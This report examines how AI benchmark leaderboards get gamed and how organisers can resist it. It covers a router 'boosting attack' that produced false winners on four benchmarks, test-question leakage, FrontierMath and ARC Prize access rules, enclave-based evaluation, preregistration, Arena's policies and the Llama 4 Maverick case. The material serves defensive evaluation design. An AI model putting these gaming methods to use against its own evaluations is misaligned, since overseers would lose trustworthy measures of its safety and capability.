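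Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a set of published task profiles, each listing a model's score on every task. For each new submission, it finds the task weights that give the submission its largest lead over the whole set. If that lead is large enough in a noisy comparison, the algorithm adds noise to the submission's profile and publishes it. Otherwise it publishes nothing new. This works well in theory when there are few criteria, but with many criteria too many submissions can qualify. Whether a simpler method could protect real benchmarks with a realistic number of questions is still an open problem.

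### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger with a version of the boosting attack that uses models' answers in place of yes-or-no guesses. They worked from stored results of real models, so they could score new combinations without running any model again. They picked two strong models with different weaknesses and created thousands of "routers", programs that send each prompt to one model or the other according to a random rule. They then submitted the routers, noted which ones the leaderboard gave feedback on, and built a final router by majority vote.

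The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the leaderboard published a router's task profile unless the router was "dominated", meaning an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the other, it published a single average score, and only when a router set a new record. A false winner is a final router that came first among the real models on the reused questions but not on a separate set about twice as large. Each figure comes from 250 trials with different splits of the questions.

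| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners with task profiles | False winners with a single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench (October 2024) | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
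| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the separate questions in any trial, so every apparent win on the reused questions was false. On HELM Capabilities, the final router built from task profiles had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the separate ones.

The amount of feedback explains much of the difference between the two columns. On HELM Capabilities, about 1,000 random routers received feedback when the leaderboard published task profiles, but only about two did when it published a single score. On HELM Lite, almost no random router beat the existing record, so the single score gave the attacker almost no feedback.

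Returning only a single score still protected the other three benchmarks poorly. One likely reason is that the attacker started with models near the top and tried thousands of combinations, so a small lucky gain could be enough for first place. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions, so chance could change scores considerably.

Requiring a larger improvement before giving feedback reduced the rate of false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point reduced it to 8.4% with a single score, but only to 66.8% with task profiles. Larger margins reduced the rates further but also withheld real improvements, and beyond a certain size they made the published best score less accurate.

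The attack shows that benchmarks with rich feedback are vulnerable. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the problem. A budget of 32,768 submissions is more than a thousand times the 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena, and developers normally try to build better models, not random routers. Single-score leaderboards have held up well, but the experiment means that an organiser can't assume task-level feedback is therefore safe.

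### What each option costs honest developers

Full scores, especially with a breakdown by task, are the most useful feedback for an honest developer. A sudden drop in mathematics might reveal a formatting bug that an overall score would hide. An organiser can provide this detail on one set of questions and rank models on another. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends basing final results only on examples for which participants never received any accuracy score. Splitting the questions makes both scores less precise. If the organiser of a 1,000-question test keeps 700 questions for the final ranking and uses the other 300 for feedback, the standard error of a 50% score rises from 1.6 points to 1.9 for the ranking and 2.9 for the feedback.

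Rounding is easy to explain but protects less than it seems to. Suppose the organiser of the coin-toss test rounds every score to the nearest 5 points. Most random sheets will show 50%, but about 11 in 100 will show 45% or 55%, and these reveal the most about the answers. Using only these sheets, the attacker still gets about 58%. An honest developer whose model improves by 2 points has only a 40% chance of seeing the displayed score change. Rounding works better as part of the Ladder, which also withholds the scores of submissions that don't beat the record.

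The organiser could go further and return a single bit, which tells the developer only whether the submission beat its previous best, not by how much it improved or fell short. The lost detail may not matter much, since Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found that AI research agents did about as well with one bit as with full scores. One-bit feedback still needs a minimum margin for improvements or a limit on their number, because otherwise an attacker could change one answer at a time and learn the whole answer key. With 5,000 questions, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' formula puts every record score within 4.7 points of its true level with 95% confidence.

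Delaying results slows developers who adapt step by step, but it doesn't stop the boosting attack, which needs only one batch of scores. Delay is more effective if each batch of submissions is scored on new questions. With r batches, the error is about √(r × log k / n), so the number of questions must grow with the number of batches but hardly at all with the number of submissions. Waiting can cost honest developers money, though, since they may have only a few weeks to profit from a new model's lead.

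A submission quota limits every attack that depends on repeated scores, and it lets the organiser give full scores to everyone who stays within it. On the 1,000-question coin-toss test, ten submissions get an attacker to only about 53%, barely more than picking the best of ten random sheets. The quota has to apply to each developer rather than to each account or model name. It is hardest on developers that lose attempts to technical failures and on those with many different models to test. An organiser can help these developers by not counting runs that crash before producing a score and by providing unranked practice questions.

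## Keeping test questions secret

Limiting feedback does little good if a developer can read the test questions and train its model on them. An organiser can publish the questions, hide them from the public but send them to developers' servers during testing, or run the test so that no developer receives them.

### What each level of secrecy prevents

When test questions are public, a developer may train on them by accident, because training data include so much of the web. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of 31 models.

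The possible gain is easy to estimate. Suppose a model's true pass rate is p, and it has learned the answers to a random share f of the questions. Its score rises by

f × (1 − p)

because it would have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. A model with a true rate of 60% that has learned a tenth of the answers gains 4 points. If its rivals have learned none, this is an unequal distortion, and it is larger than many leads at the top of a ranking.

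In most tests of closed models, the organiser sends hidden questions through the developer's API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. As with prompts on Arena, the developer can keep every question its servers receive. It doesn't normally get the answer key, but it could pay experts or use a stronger model to work out the answers.

With an open-weight model, the organiser can avoid this by downloading the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running the test on its own machines. Developers of closed models rarely share their weights.

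| Where the questions go | Who can read them | Effect on fit to content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | Everyone | None |
| Developers' servers | The organiser and each developer it tests | Prevents accidental training on web copies, but developers could still keep the questions |
| Only machines that developers can't read | The organiser | Prevents it, except for what developers learn from scores |

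Keeping test questions secret doesn't limit the number of tries, so developers can still gain just as much from luck. It also does little to stop them from fitting a model to what the test rewards. A developer that knows the judge rates long answers higher can make its model's answers longer without seeing any of the questions.

### Leaks through ordinary use

Researchers can leak a benchmark's questions by testing a model on them. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed papers from ChatGPT's first ten months. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on requests sent through its API. Of 212 papers that evaluated the models behind ChatGPT, 90 used the website. By the review's count, those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

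That total is rough. When a paper didn't say how much of a dataset it had used, Balloccu and colleagues usually assumed all of it, which could make the total too high. When several papers had used different amounts of the same dataset, the team counted only the largest amount, which could make the total too low. About 94% of the samples came from datasets the team counted in full, and under 6% from portions set aside for testing or development.

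Most of these papers date from before March 2023, when OpenAI opened the API. But some researchers were still using the website in September, in some cases because it was free.

The review documents exposure but can't show that OpenAI trained on the samples. Balloccu and colleagues argue that the samples would have been useful for training because researchers had supplied instructions for each task and sometimes the correct answers. The samples would also be hard to filter out, because researchers often reword test questions or surround them with other text. The review cites a finding by Aiyappa and colleagues that, after updates, ChatGPT did better on benchmarks it had already been exposed to, but general improvements to the model could also explain this.

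An organiser can reduce the risk that a developer trains on its test questions by using an API whose terms rule out training and by getting a written agreement that the developer will delete the prompts. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, write that such agreements have long kept test prompts confidential, but that prompts could still get into later training by accident. Once the questions are on the developer's servers, the organiser has no direct way to check whether this has happened.

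### How ARC Prize divides its tasks

The non-profit ARC Prize uses all three levels of secrecy for its ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two versions, a model has to work out the rule behind a puzzle and answer with a grid. In the third, it plays small games.

ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice. It uses a "semi-private" set for its main leaderboard and sends those tasks to model developers' APIs. For ARC-AGI-2, this set has 120 tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Only a few trusted parties have access to a third, fully private set.

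ARC Prize currently requires every company it tests to agree not to retain any data. It keeps web search off because a model could put a task on the web while looking something up. Commercial APIs must have more than $10 million in monthly revenue to receive the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize argues that companies with many customers have more reason to build models that work beyond the benchmark. The requirement favours large developers, although outside teams with open-source systems can apply for verification. ARC Prize acknowledges that the tasks may still leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

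ARC Prize uses its fully private set to decide its cash competition. In 2025, it based the running standings on semi-private tasks and the final ranking on private ones, and entrants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. They could tune their programs to the semi-private set, but not to the tasks that decided the prize. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* describes an earlier competition in which programs ran on Kaggle without internet access, so they couldn't send the tasks to anyone. This method requires entrants to hand over a complete program, which some may be unwilling to do.

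ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. The program icecuber, which won a 2020 competition, solved 39% of the public tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. A system by Ryan Greenblatt solved 42% of the public tasks and 43% of the semi-private ones. Part of icecuber's gap is probably due to difficulty, because ARC Prize now says that the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 are easier. But the 22-point gap would still fail ARC Prize's current rule for verifying outside teams' results on ARC-AGI-1, which allows a gap of at most 10 points.

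The limit for ARC-AGI-2 is 3 points, which is very strict for 120 tasks. If a system solves about half of them, its score has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the tasks behave like a random sample, chance variation in the semi-private set alone would make such a system exceed the limit about half the time, even without gaming the benchmark.

Similar scores on the two sets don't rule out a leak, because a system that has learned the answers to both will also score about equally on them. ARC Prize also warns that a narrowing gap can mean the semi-private tasks have become exposed.

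The policy says the tests are "not a development tool" and that companies shouldn't expect to keep improving their models using ARC Prize's feedback. But it doesn't limit the number of tests per developer.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A hidden test can give one developer an advantage if that developer paid for it. The research group Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems.

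Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's role. Epoch AI got permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and then disclosed the partnership but not who owned the problems or could see them. It published those details after public criticism, while it was still finalising the holdout set. Many of the mathematicians who contributed hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

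In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials in training. One reader urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and Epoch AI's statement contains no evidence that OpenAI did so.

A promise not to train on the problems addresses only part of the risk, because a developer that has both the questions and solutions can still run the test as often as it likes and choose between model variants by their scores. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but it couldn't share the problems with OpenAI's rivals without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI was therefore the only developer that could run unlimited private tests, whether or not it did.

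The holdout set gives Epoch AI an independent check, but with only 50 problems it can detect only a large distortion. If a model solves about half the problems in each set, the gap between its scores on the 250 exposed problems and the 50 held-out ones has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance. Withholding only the solutions also becomes less effective as models get better at mathematics, because a developer can have its strongest model solve the problems.

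Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. Disclosure lets readers judge the risk, but it doesn't end OpenAI's access to the original problems. ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies, but its policy is to give sponsors no privileged access to its hidden tasks.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

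To test a closed model, either the evaluator has to reveal its prompts to the developer or the developer has to reveal its weights to the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs a way to protect both the prompts and the weights. Google DeepMind announced a trial of one such method on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the method as a cryptographic "box" in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

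The box is a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that no software can read out. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. One party rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks this against the software it has agreed to.
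3. The developer sends in its weights and code, and the evaluator sends in its prompts and code, all encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages if a program confirms that these use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they have chosen.

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI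 alone decrypted and graded the answers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and that the testers couldn't see the weights. OpenMined is the non-profit that makes PySyft, the software that managed the exchange. In 2024, Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute tried an earlier version with the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the data were both public, so neither side had anything secret to protect.

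AVERI's test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it in the pilot. They don't give a monetary cost. They write that the main burden was the staff time needed for legal agreements and code review. The largest models need many chips, and a secure multi-chip cluster is still future work.

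The pilot did not fully prove that Google couldn't see the prompts. An enclave's privacy normally depends on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and too hard to rewrite with open functions, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code. Outsiders also can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system to check against the fingerprint, and Google's own services sign and verify the report that contains the fingerprint.

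AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, though less than with an ordinary API. Prompts sent to an API can end up in a training set because someone forgot to delete a log. Someone at Google would probably have had to break the enclave's protection on purpose to read the prompts inside it. Using a cloud company independent of the developer would reduce the risk further.

The term "double-blind" is also open to objection. In a medical trial, it means that neither the patients nor the researchers know who received which treatment. The pilot offered mutual confidentiality, but AVERI's graders knew whose model they were judging, so the method did nothing to prevent bias in grading.

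A developer could still test 27 variants in an enclave as easily as one and, if it receives each score, publish only the best. But no test can start without the evaluator's approval, so the evaluator can at least count the runs and refuse further ones.

### Replacing the questions

Regular replacement works even if the old questions have leaked. If an organiser replaces a share r of the questions, the gain from learned answers falls to

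(1 − r) × f × (1 − p)

A model with a true pass rate of 60% that has learned the answers to a fifth of the old questions would gain 8 points on the old test. It would gain 6 points if the organiser replaced a quarter of the questions, and none if the organiser replaced them all. Replacing questions also removes the advantage developers get from what they have worked out from scores on the old ones, which secrecy can't do.

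Good questions are expensive. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and an organiser that needs a new set every year has to raise the money each time. If developers provide it, replacing questions to prevent leaks could create the same conflict over access. Secrecy makes each set usable for longer, but organisers still need new ones because private benchmarks seem to saturate about as fast as public ones.

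New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which also makes scores harder to compare over time. Difficulty has varied even between task sets within a single version of ARC Prize's benchmark. The public tasks were easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but harder than them in ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize allows a gap of up to 15 points.

The most direct solution is to run older models on the new questions. Suppose last year's best model scored 70% on the old set, and on the new set it scores 60% while this year's model scores 66%. The newer model is 6 points better, although its published score is 4 points lower. But retesting can be expensive. ARC Prize caps the cost of a run at $10,000, so retesting 30 models at that limit would cost $300,000. Developers may also have withdrawn some of the older models.

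Reusing some old questions to link one test to the next is easier but riskier, because those questions are the most likely to have leaked. If this year's models have learned a fifth of the answers, they will do well on the reused questions and comparatively badly on the new ones. The organiser might then overestimate how hard the new questions are and raise everyone's scores to compensate. A few open-weight models make a better link, because the organiser can keep copies and run them on every new set for years without showing any developer the questions.

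Replacing a secret test can also make it easier to trust. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks raise issues of trust. Outsiders can't tell whether a hidden test contains ambiguous questions or wrong answers. An organiser that replaces its whole test each year can publish the old one, with its answer key, once that test no longer affects the ranking. Readers would find any mistakes a year late, but the organiser could still correct the old scores.

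## Rules for submitting, withdrawing and publishing results

Developers that never see the test questions can still benefit from luck by testing twenty variants and releasing the one that scores highest. To prevent this, an organiser needs rules about who may test, how many variants each developer may enter, what developers must register beforehand, whether they can withdraw results, which results become public, and whether they must release the same model they tested.

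Arena's rules are the best documented, because critics proposed specific changes and Arena has since rewritten its policy several times. Singh and colleagues ended their audit with five recommendations, which the table compares with the policy Arena published on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which may withdraw an unreleased model during its test | Refused |
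| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer | Developers may test several variants, as far as Arena's capacity allows | Refused |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model for several reasons, such as a newer version, and has no quotas | Not adopted |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions | Not adopted |
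| List every model that Arena removes | Arena keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles | Adopted |

Singh and colleagues suggested retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each of the three licence groups. LMArena promised clearer retirement rules in its reply but didn't discuss quotas. One objection to such quotas is that if proprietary models are stronger overall, good proprietary models would be removed while weaker open ones stayed. The first two recommendations matter most for repeated testing, and LMArena rejected both.

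### Who may test

Open entry is the fairest rule in principle, but votes and staff time are limited, so most organisers have to choose which models to include. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* described its choice of new models as "rather ad-hoc" and based on what seemed to interest the community. Informal rules favour developers who already have the organiser's attention. In November 2024, Singh and colleagues asked Arena why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely. They learned only afterwards that some developers were privately testing several variants.

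After the audit, LMArena wrote into its policy that developers "are all allowed" to test several variants. By October 2026, Arena was using a version of the policy without the word "all". The change may be only stylistic, but LMArena had promised to state explicitly that the permission applies equally to all developers.

The later version also restricts which models can join the public leaderboard. In 2025 a company could list a service built on another developer's model if it disclosed the underlying models and kept the service unchanged. Arena now lists only "first-party" models, meaning those offered by the company that made them, and only if they are available worldwide. This makes it harder to enter one model twice through a partner company, but it also keeps out firms that build good products on other companies' models.

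### How many variants

A limit of three private variants at a time is easy to enforce, but a developer can get round it by testing variants in succession. If each test takes a week, the developer can test 27 variants in nine weeks. Singh and colleagues also propose a stricter limit on the total number of variants per model launch, counted across the whole company. They want a company-wide count because an organiser that accesses models through an API can't check a claim that two entries differ in size or type.

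A per-launch limit is hard on a company that launches a family of five models at once, and it invites arguments about what counts as one launch. A yearly allowance that developers can use as they like would avoid most of these problems.

Any cap also makes it harder for developers to find their best variant. In the earlier example of variants that differ in true level, cutting a developer from 27 tests to three would lower its expected gain from about 24 points to 10. Nearly three-quarters of the lost points would have come from finding a variant that users really prefer. A cap still seems right for a ranking, because a rival that tests once gets none of this benefit and developers can recruit their own testers for product research.

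TechCrunch reported that LMArena rejected both a cap on private tests and the publication of their scores. Its policy allows private tests "subject to our system's constraints". This limit depends on LMArena's capacity and will loosen as LMArena grows.

### Registering a test beforehand

Registering a test means recording the plan before seeing any results. On a leaderboard, a useful record would state the exact model, how many other variants the developer is entering, and which result will count.

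*Evaluation Cards* cites a draft protocol, Prep-eval, for registering and reporting AI evaluations, but according to *Reproducibility* (2025), the places where AI researchers publish don't require registration. *Reproducibility* argues that they should. It cites survey evidence that researchers find registration stressful and slow but recommend it anyway.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a way to make only the first run count. P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting one that gives the desired result, which a researcher using language models can do just by switching models or settings. In the study, researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their final protocol and a rule for which future models would be eligible. Only the first eligible model released after that, xAI's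 Grok 4.20, counted as the confirmatory test. They treated five later models as exploratory follow-ups.

A protocol written before a model exists can't be tuned to that model. On a leaderboard, however, the developer controls the model. The developer should therefore commit to one version of it, for instance by depositing a digital fingerprint of its weights, before the organiser draws the questions. The first complete run would then count, and the organiser would label any later run as a repeat.

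A few researchers have also kept a record of every attempt. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a small study of a system for writing personalised content, fixed its data, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal test. The researchers limited how often they could change the system and kept all failed attempts. After revealing the formal dataset, they could not tune a new version on it and present the result as independent evidence.

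*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a much larger record. Its researchers logged 147 amendments to their registered plan, kept every negative result, and stopped and redid four defective runs. So many amendments suggest that a detailed plan for an AI evaluation will change, and that an organiser should record changes instead of forbidding them. The researchers in both studies enforced their own rules, so neither study is evidence that commercial developers would accept the same rules.

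### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine has tried registration on a large scale. A clinical trial has a primary outcome, the main result it is designed to measure, such as deaths within a year. If that result is disappointing, researchers may be tempted to promote a better-looking one, much as a developer may release whichever variant scored best.

*Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* reviews the evidence from before registration was common. One study found that 40% of trials had a different primary outcome in the publication than in the original protocol. Another found that 62% of publications had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. Statistically significant outcomes were about three times as likely to be published as other outcomes. In 2005 a committee of leading medical journal editors responded by requiring trials to register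 before enrolling their first patient if they were to be published.

Many researchers complied, though far from all. The share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, according to *Registration of published randomized trials*.

The most striking evidence that registration helped comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. The main American registry opened in 2000, so registration may well have stopped researchers from picking favourable outcomes. But ordinary treatment may also have improved over those decades, leaving new drugs less room to help, and a before-and-after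 comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Studies that compare registry entries with published papers are less encouraging. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 of them and found that, in the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The earlier figures of 40% and 62% came from full protocols, which usually contain more detail than a registry entry, so the lower figure may not reflect a real improvement.

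Some researchers also registered trials without binding themselves to a primary outcome. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* checked 559 publications and found that 92 of the trials had been registered only after they ended, while 74 had no clear primary outcome in the registry. Of the 389 trials with a clear outcome registered in time, a third still changed it, most often by leaving it out or no longer calling it primary.

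Some of these changes are probably innocent, but they don't look random. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of trials in gastroenterology and liver disease, 32 of the 56 discrepancies examined favoured a significant result. Even in leading journals that endorse registration, 18% of trials had a discrepancy, and *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* concludes that endorsing registration isn't enough.

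Registration probably reduced selective reporting in medicine, but by less than it could have, because journals kept publishing papers that departed from their registry entries. Registration is easier to enforce on an AI leaderboard because the organiser holds both the registrations and the scores. The leaderboard's software can refuse late registrations and automatically publish the result that the developer said would count.

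Registration also doesn't guarantee that a result will be published. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that only 36% of completed trials had posted results for 2007, the year the American registry opened its results database. The figure for earlier years was between 8.7% and 24.5%. An organiser should therefore set a publication date when it accepts a registration.

### Withdrawing a result

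Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. This is the closest Arena comes to a rule that every run counts. However, a developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any point before its rating stabilises.

Withdrawing a variant from testing early is of limited use for gaming, since Arena shares a private score only after enough votes have come in. The larger loophole is that a developer can wait for the private score and, if it is poor, not release that variant. A rule against stopping tests would not prevent this, so Singh and colleagues want every private score to appear permanently on the leaderboard.

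Withdrawing a model can be justified, for example if a faulty server cuts off its answers halfway or it turns out to give dangerous advice to the public. In its 2025 policy, LMArena promised to test public models without interruption unless a technical problem arose on its own side. A fairer exception would also cover faults on the developer's side, if the developer reports them before seeing the score and the organiser can confirm them from its logs.

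Even when a developer has a valid reason to withdraw a model, the entry should stay in the record with a note such as "withdrawn after 640 votes, server fault". One such note means little, but a developer with fifteen probably has unreliable servers or is withdrawing models because they perform poorly.

### Publishing private results

Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, since it lets Arena's visitors try models in development while the developers stay anonymous. Publishing an unfinished model's score under its developer's name could reveal upcoming products to competitors, lead customers to delay purchases, or bring bad press for a model the developer never planned to sell. If every test became public immediately, developers might test elsewhere, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones.

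LMArena gave a different reason for refusing, arguing that it "makes no sense to show scores for pre-release models". In its reply to the audit, it said that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The rejected variants' scores would still help buyers interpret the released model's score, even though buyers can't use the variants themselves. A score of 1222 means something different if it was the best of 20 than if it was the only one.

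Delayed publication would meet most of these concerns. The organiser could keep private scores secret until the developer releases one of the variants, then publish the other variants' scores under anonymous labels with their vote counts. If the developer releases none, the organiser could publish the scores after six months. Competitors would still learn how many variants the developer had tried, but not what they were.

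LMArena's 2025 policy allowed it to release data on models that had never been on the leaderboard, with their names replaced by the label "anonymous". The April 2026 policy has no such provision.

Arena adopted a warning label instead. In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models privately in parallel. According to its changelog, Arena introduced a broader label, "preliminary", on 18 September 2025 for every model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. Arena now requires "enough fresh votes" to remove the label, rather than a fixed number.

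The label cautions readers, but it doesn't change the score or show how many variants the developer tested. Arena can go further by recalculating scores from fresh votes. It did this on 12 July 2026 for Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised leaderboards, counting only votes from 1 July onwards, though the changelog gives no reason.

### Llama 4 Maverick

All these rules fail if the developer can test one model and release another. That happened on Arena in April 2025.

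On 5 April, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In a passage of the announcement quoted in *Llama 4* (2025), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, Meta reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The model that earned the score was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta's fine print described it as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Anyone who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Meta had labelled the tested version experimental, but many users assumed the score belonged to the public release, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the model's second-place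 ranking, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me".

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji, while the public version's were more concise. Interconnects called the experimental model's character "juvenile" and described the released model as quite smart, with a reasonable tone. Some customers would therefore have preferred the released model, which Meta didn't enter.

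When LMArena tested the released version of Meta's Llama 4 model, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version had earlier ranked second, then dropped to fifth when LMArena switched on "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. If the lists are comparable, the adjustment accounts for only three of the 30 places between the two versions. The rest could reflect the tone of the answers, which the adjustment would miss, or real differences in their content. The Decoder also warned that many models on the list had nearly equal scores, which makes the gap in ranks look larger than the gap in quality.

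Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and called the tested model a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test sets. Al-Dahle attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that had not yet set up the new models properly.

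LMArena mostly blamed Meta. In the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have said more plainly that it had tuned the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to update its policies to prevent the same confusion from recurring.

The Verge reported that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. That is hard to reconcile with LMArena's later statement that it had always published results only for publicly available models. Either the rule was too vague to cover a special version of a public model, or LMArena didn't enforce it.

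In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account than the company had. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun was on bad terms with Meta's leadership by then, but his remark is consistent with what Meta had already disclosed in fine print about Arena. If LeCun is right, Meta substituted models on more than one leaderboard, and a buyer comparing Llama 4's published results was seeing the combined strengths of several models.

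### Making sure the released model is the tested one

Arena's 2026 policy requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical, but only from developers who use its early-release route. This route allows a model to appear on the leaderboard before it is generally available, as long as visitors can already chat with it on Arena. The developer must publicly promise general access within two weeks of the score and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

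Most developers can avoid this requirement by testing a model anonymously and then releasing it in the ordinary way, through an API or as open weights. Arena marks the score as preliminary and collects fresh votes, but its policy doesn't require the developer to confirm that the anonymous and public models are the same. The organiser could easily require confirmation whenever private votes count towards a public score. If the developer doesn't confirm this, the organiser should discard the private votes and start the count again.

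A developer's promise to release the same model that was tested is easier to check if the weights are open. The organiser can download the released files and compare their fingerprint with that of the files it tested. The developer of a closed model can change what its servers run at any time, so the organiser has to keep testing the version that customers use. Maverick was an open-weight model, so comparing fingerprints would have exposed the difference between the tested and released versions on the day of release.

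The check should also cover the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's request. A developer can make a model friendlier or more long-winded by changing this prompt, without changing the model's weights. In April 2026, Arena still allowed developers to choose a system prompt when it tested a public model. The later version of the policy no longer mentions this but doesn't forbid it.

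The best argument against a strict rule is that developers often find problems just before a launch, and some might delay a safety fix if any change meant losing their score. An organiser can avoid this by letting developers change whatever they like and attaching the old score only to the old version. The developer then loses a few days of publicity while the new version collects votes.

### Repeated attempts at a pass mark

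Some evaluations are used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or complies with a rule. Repeated testing is more dangerous in these evaluations than on a leaderboard, because a single lucky pass can be enough to release an unsafe model. On a leaderboard, each extra test tends to raise the best score by less than the one before, and a lucky score is only a few points too high.

If an unsafe model passes a test by luck with probability q, the chance that it passes at least once in k independent attempts is

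1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 5%, the chance of at least one pass is 10% after two attempts, 23% after five and 51% after 14. A developer with 27 equally unsafe variants would have a 75% chance of at least one passing.

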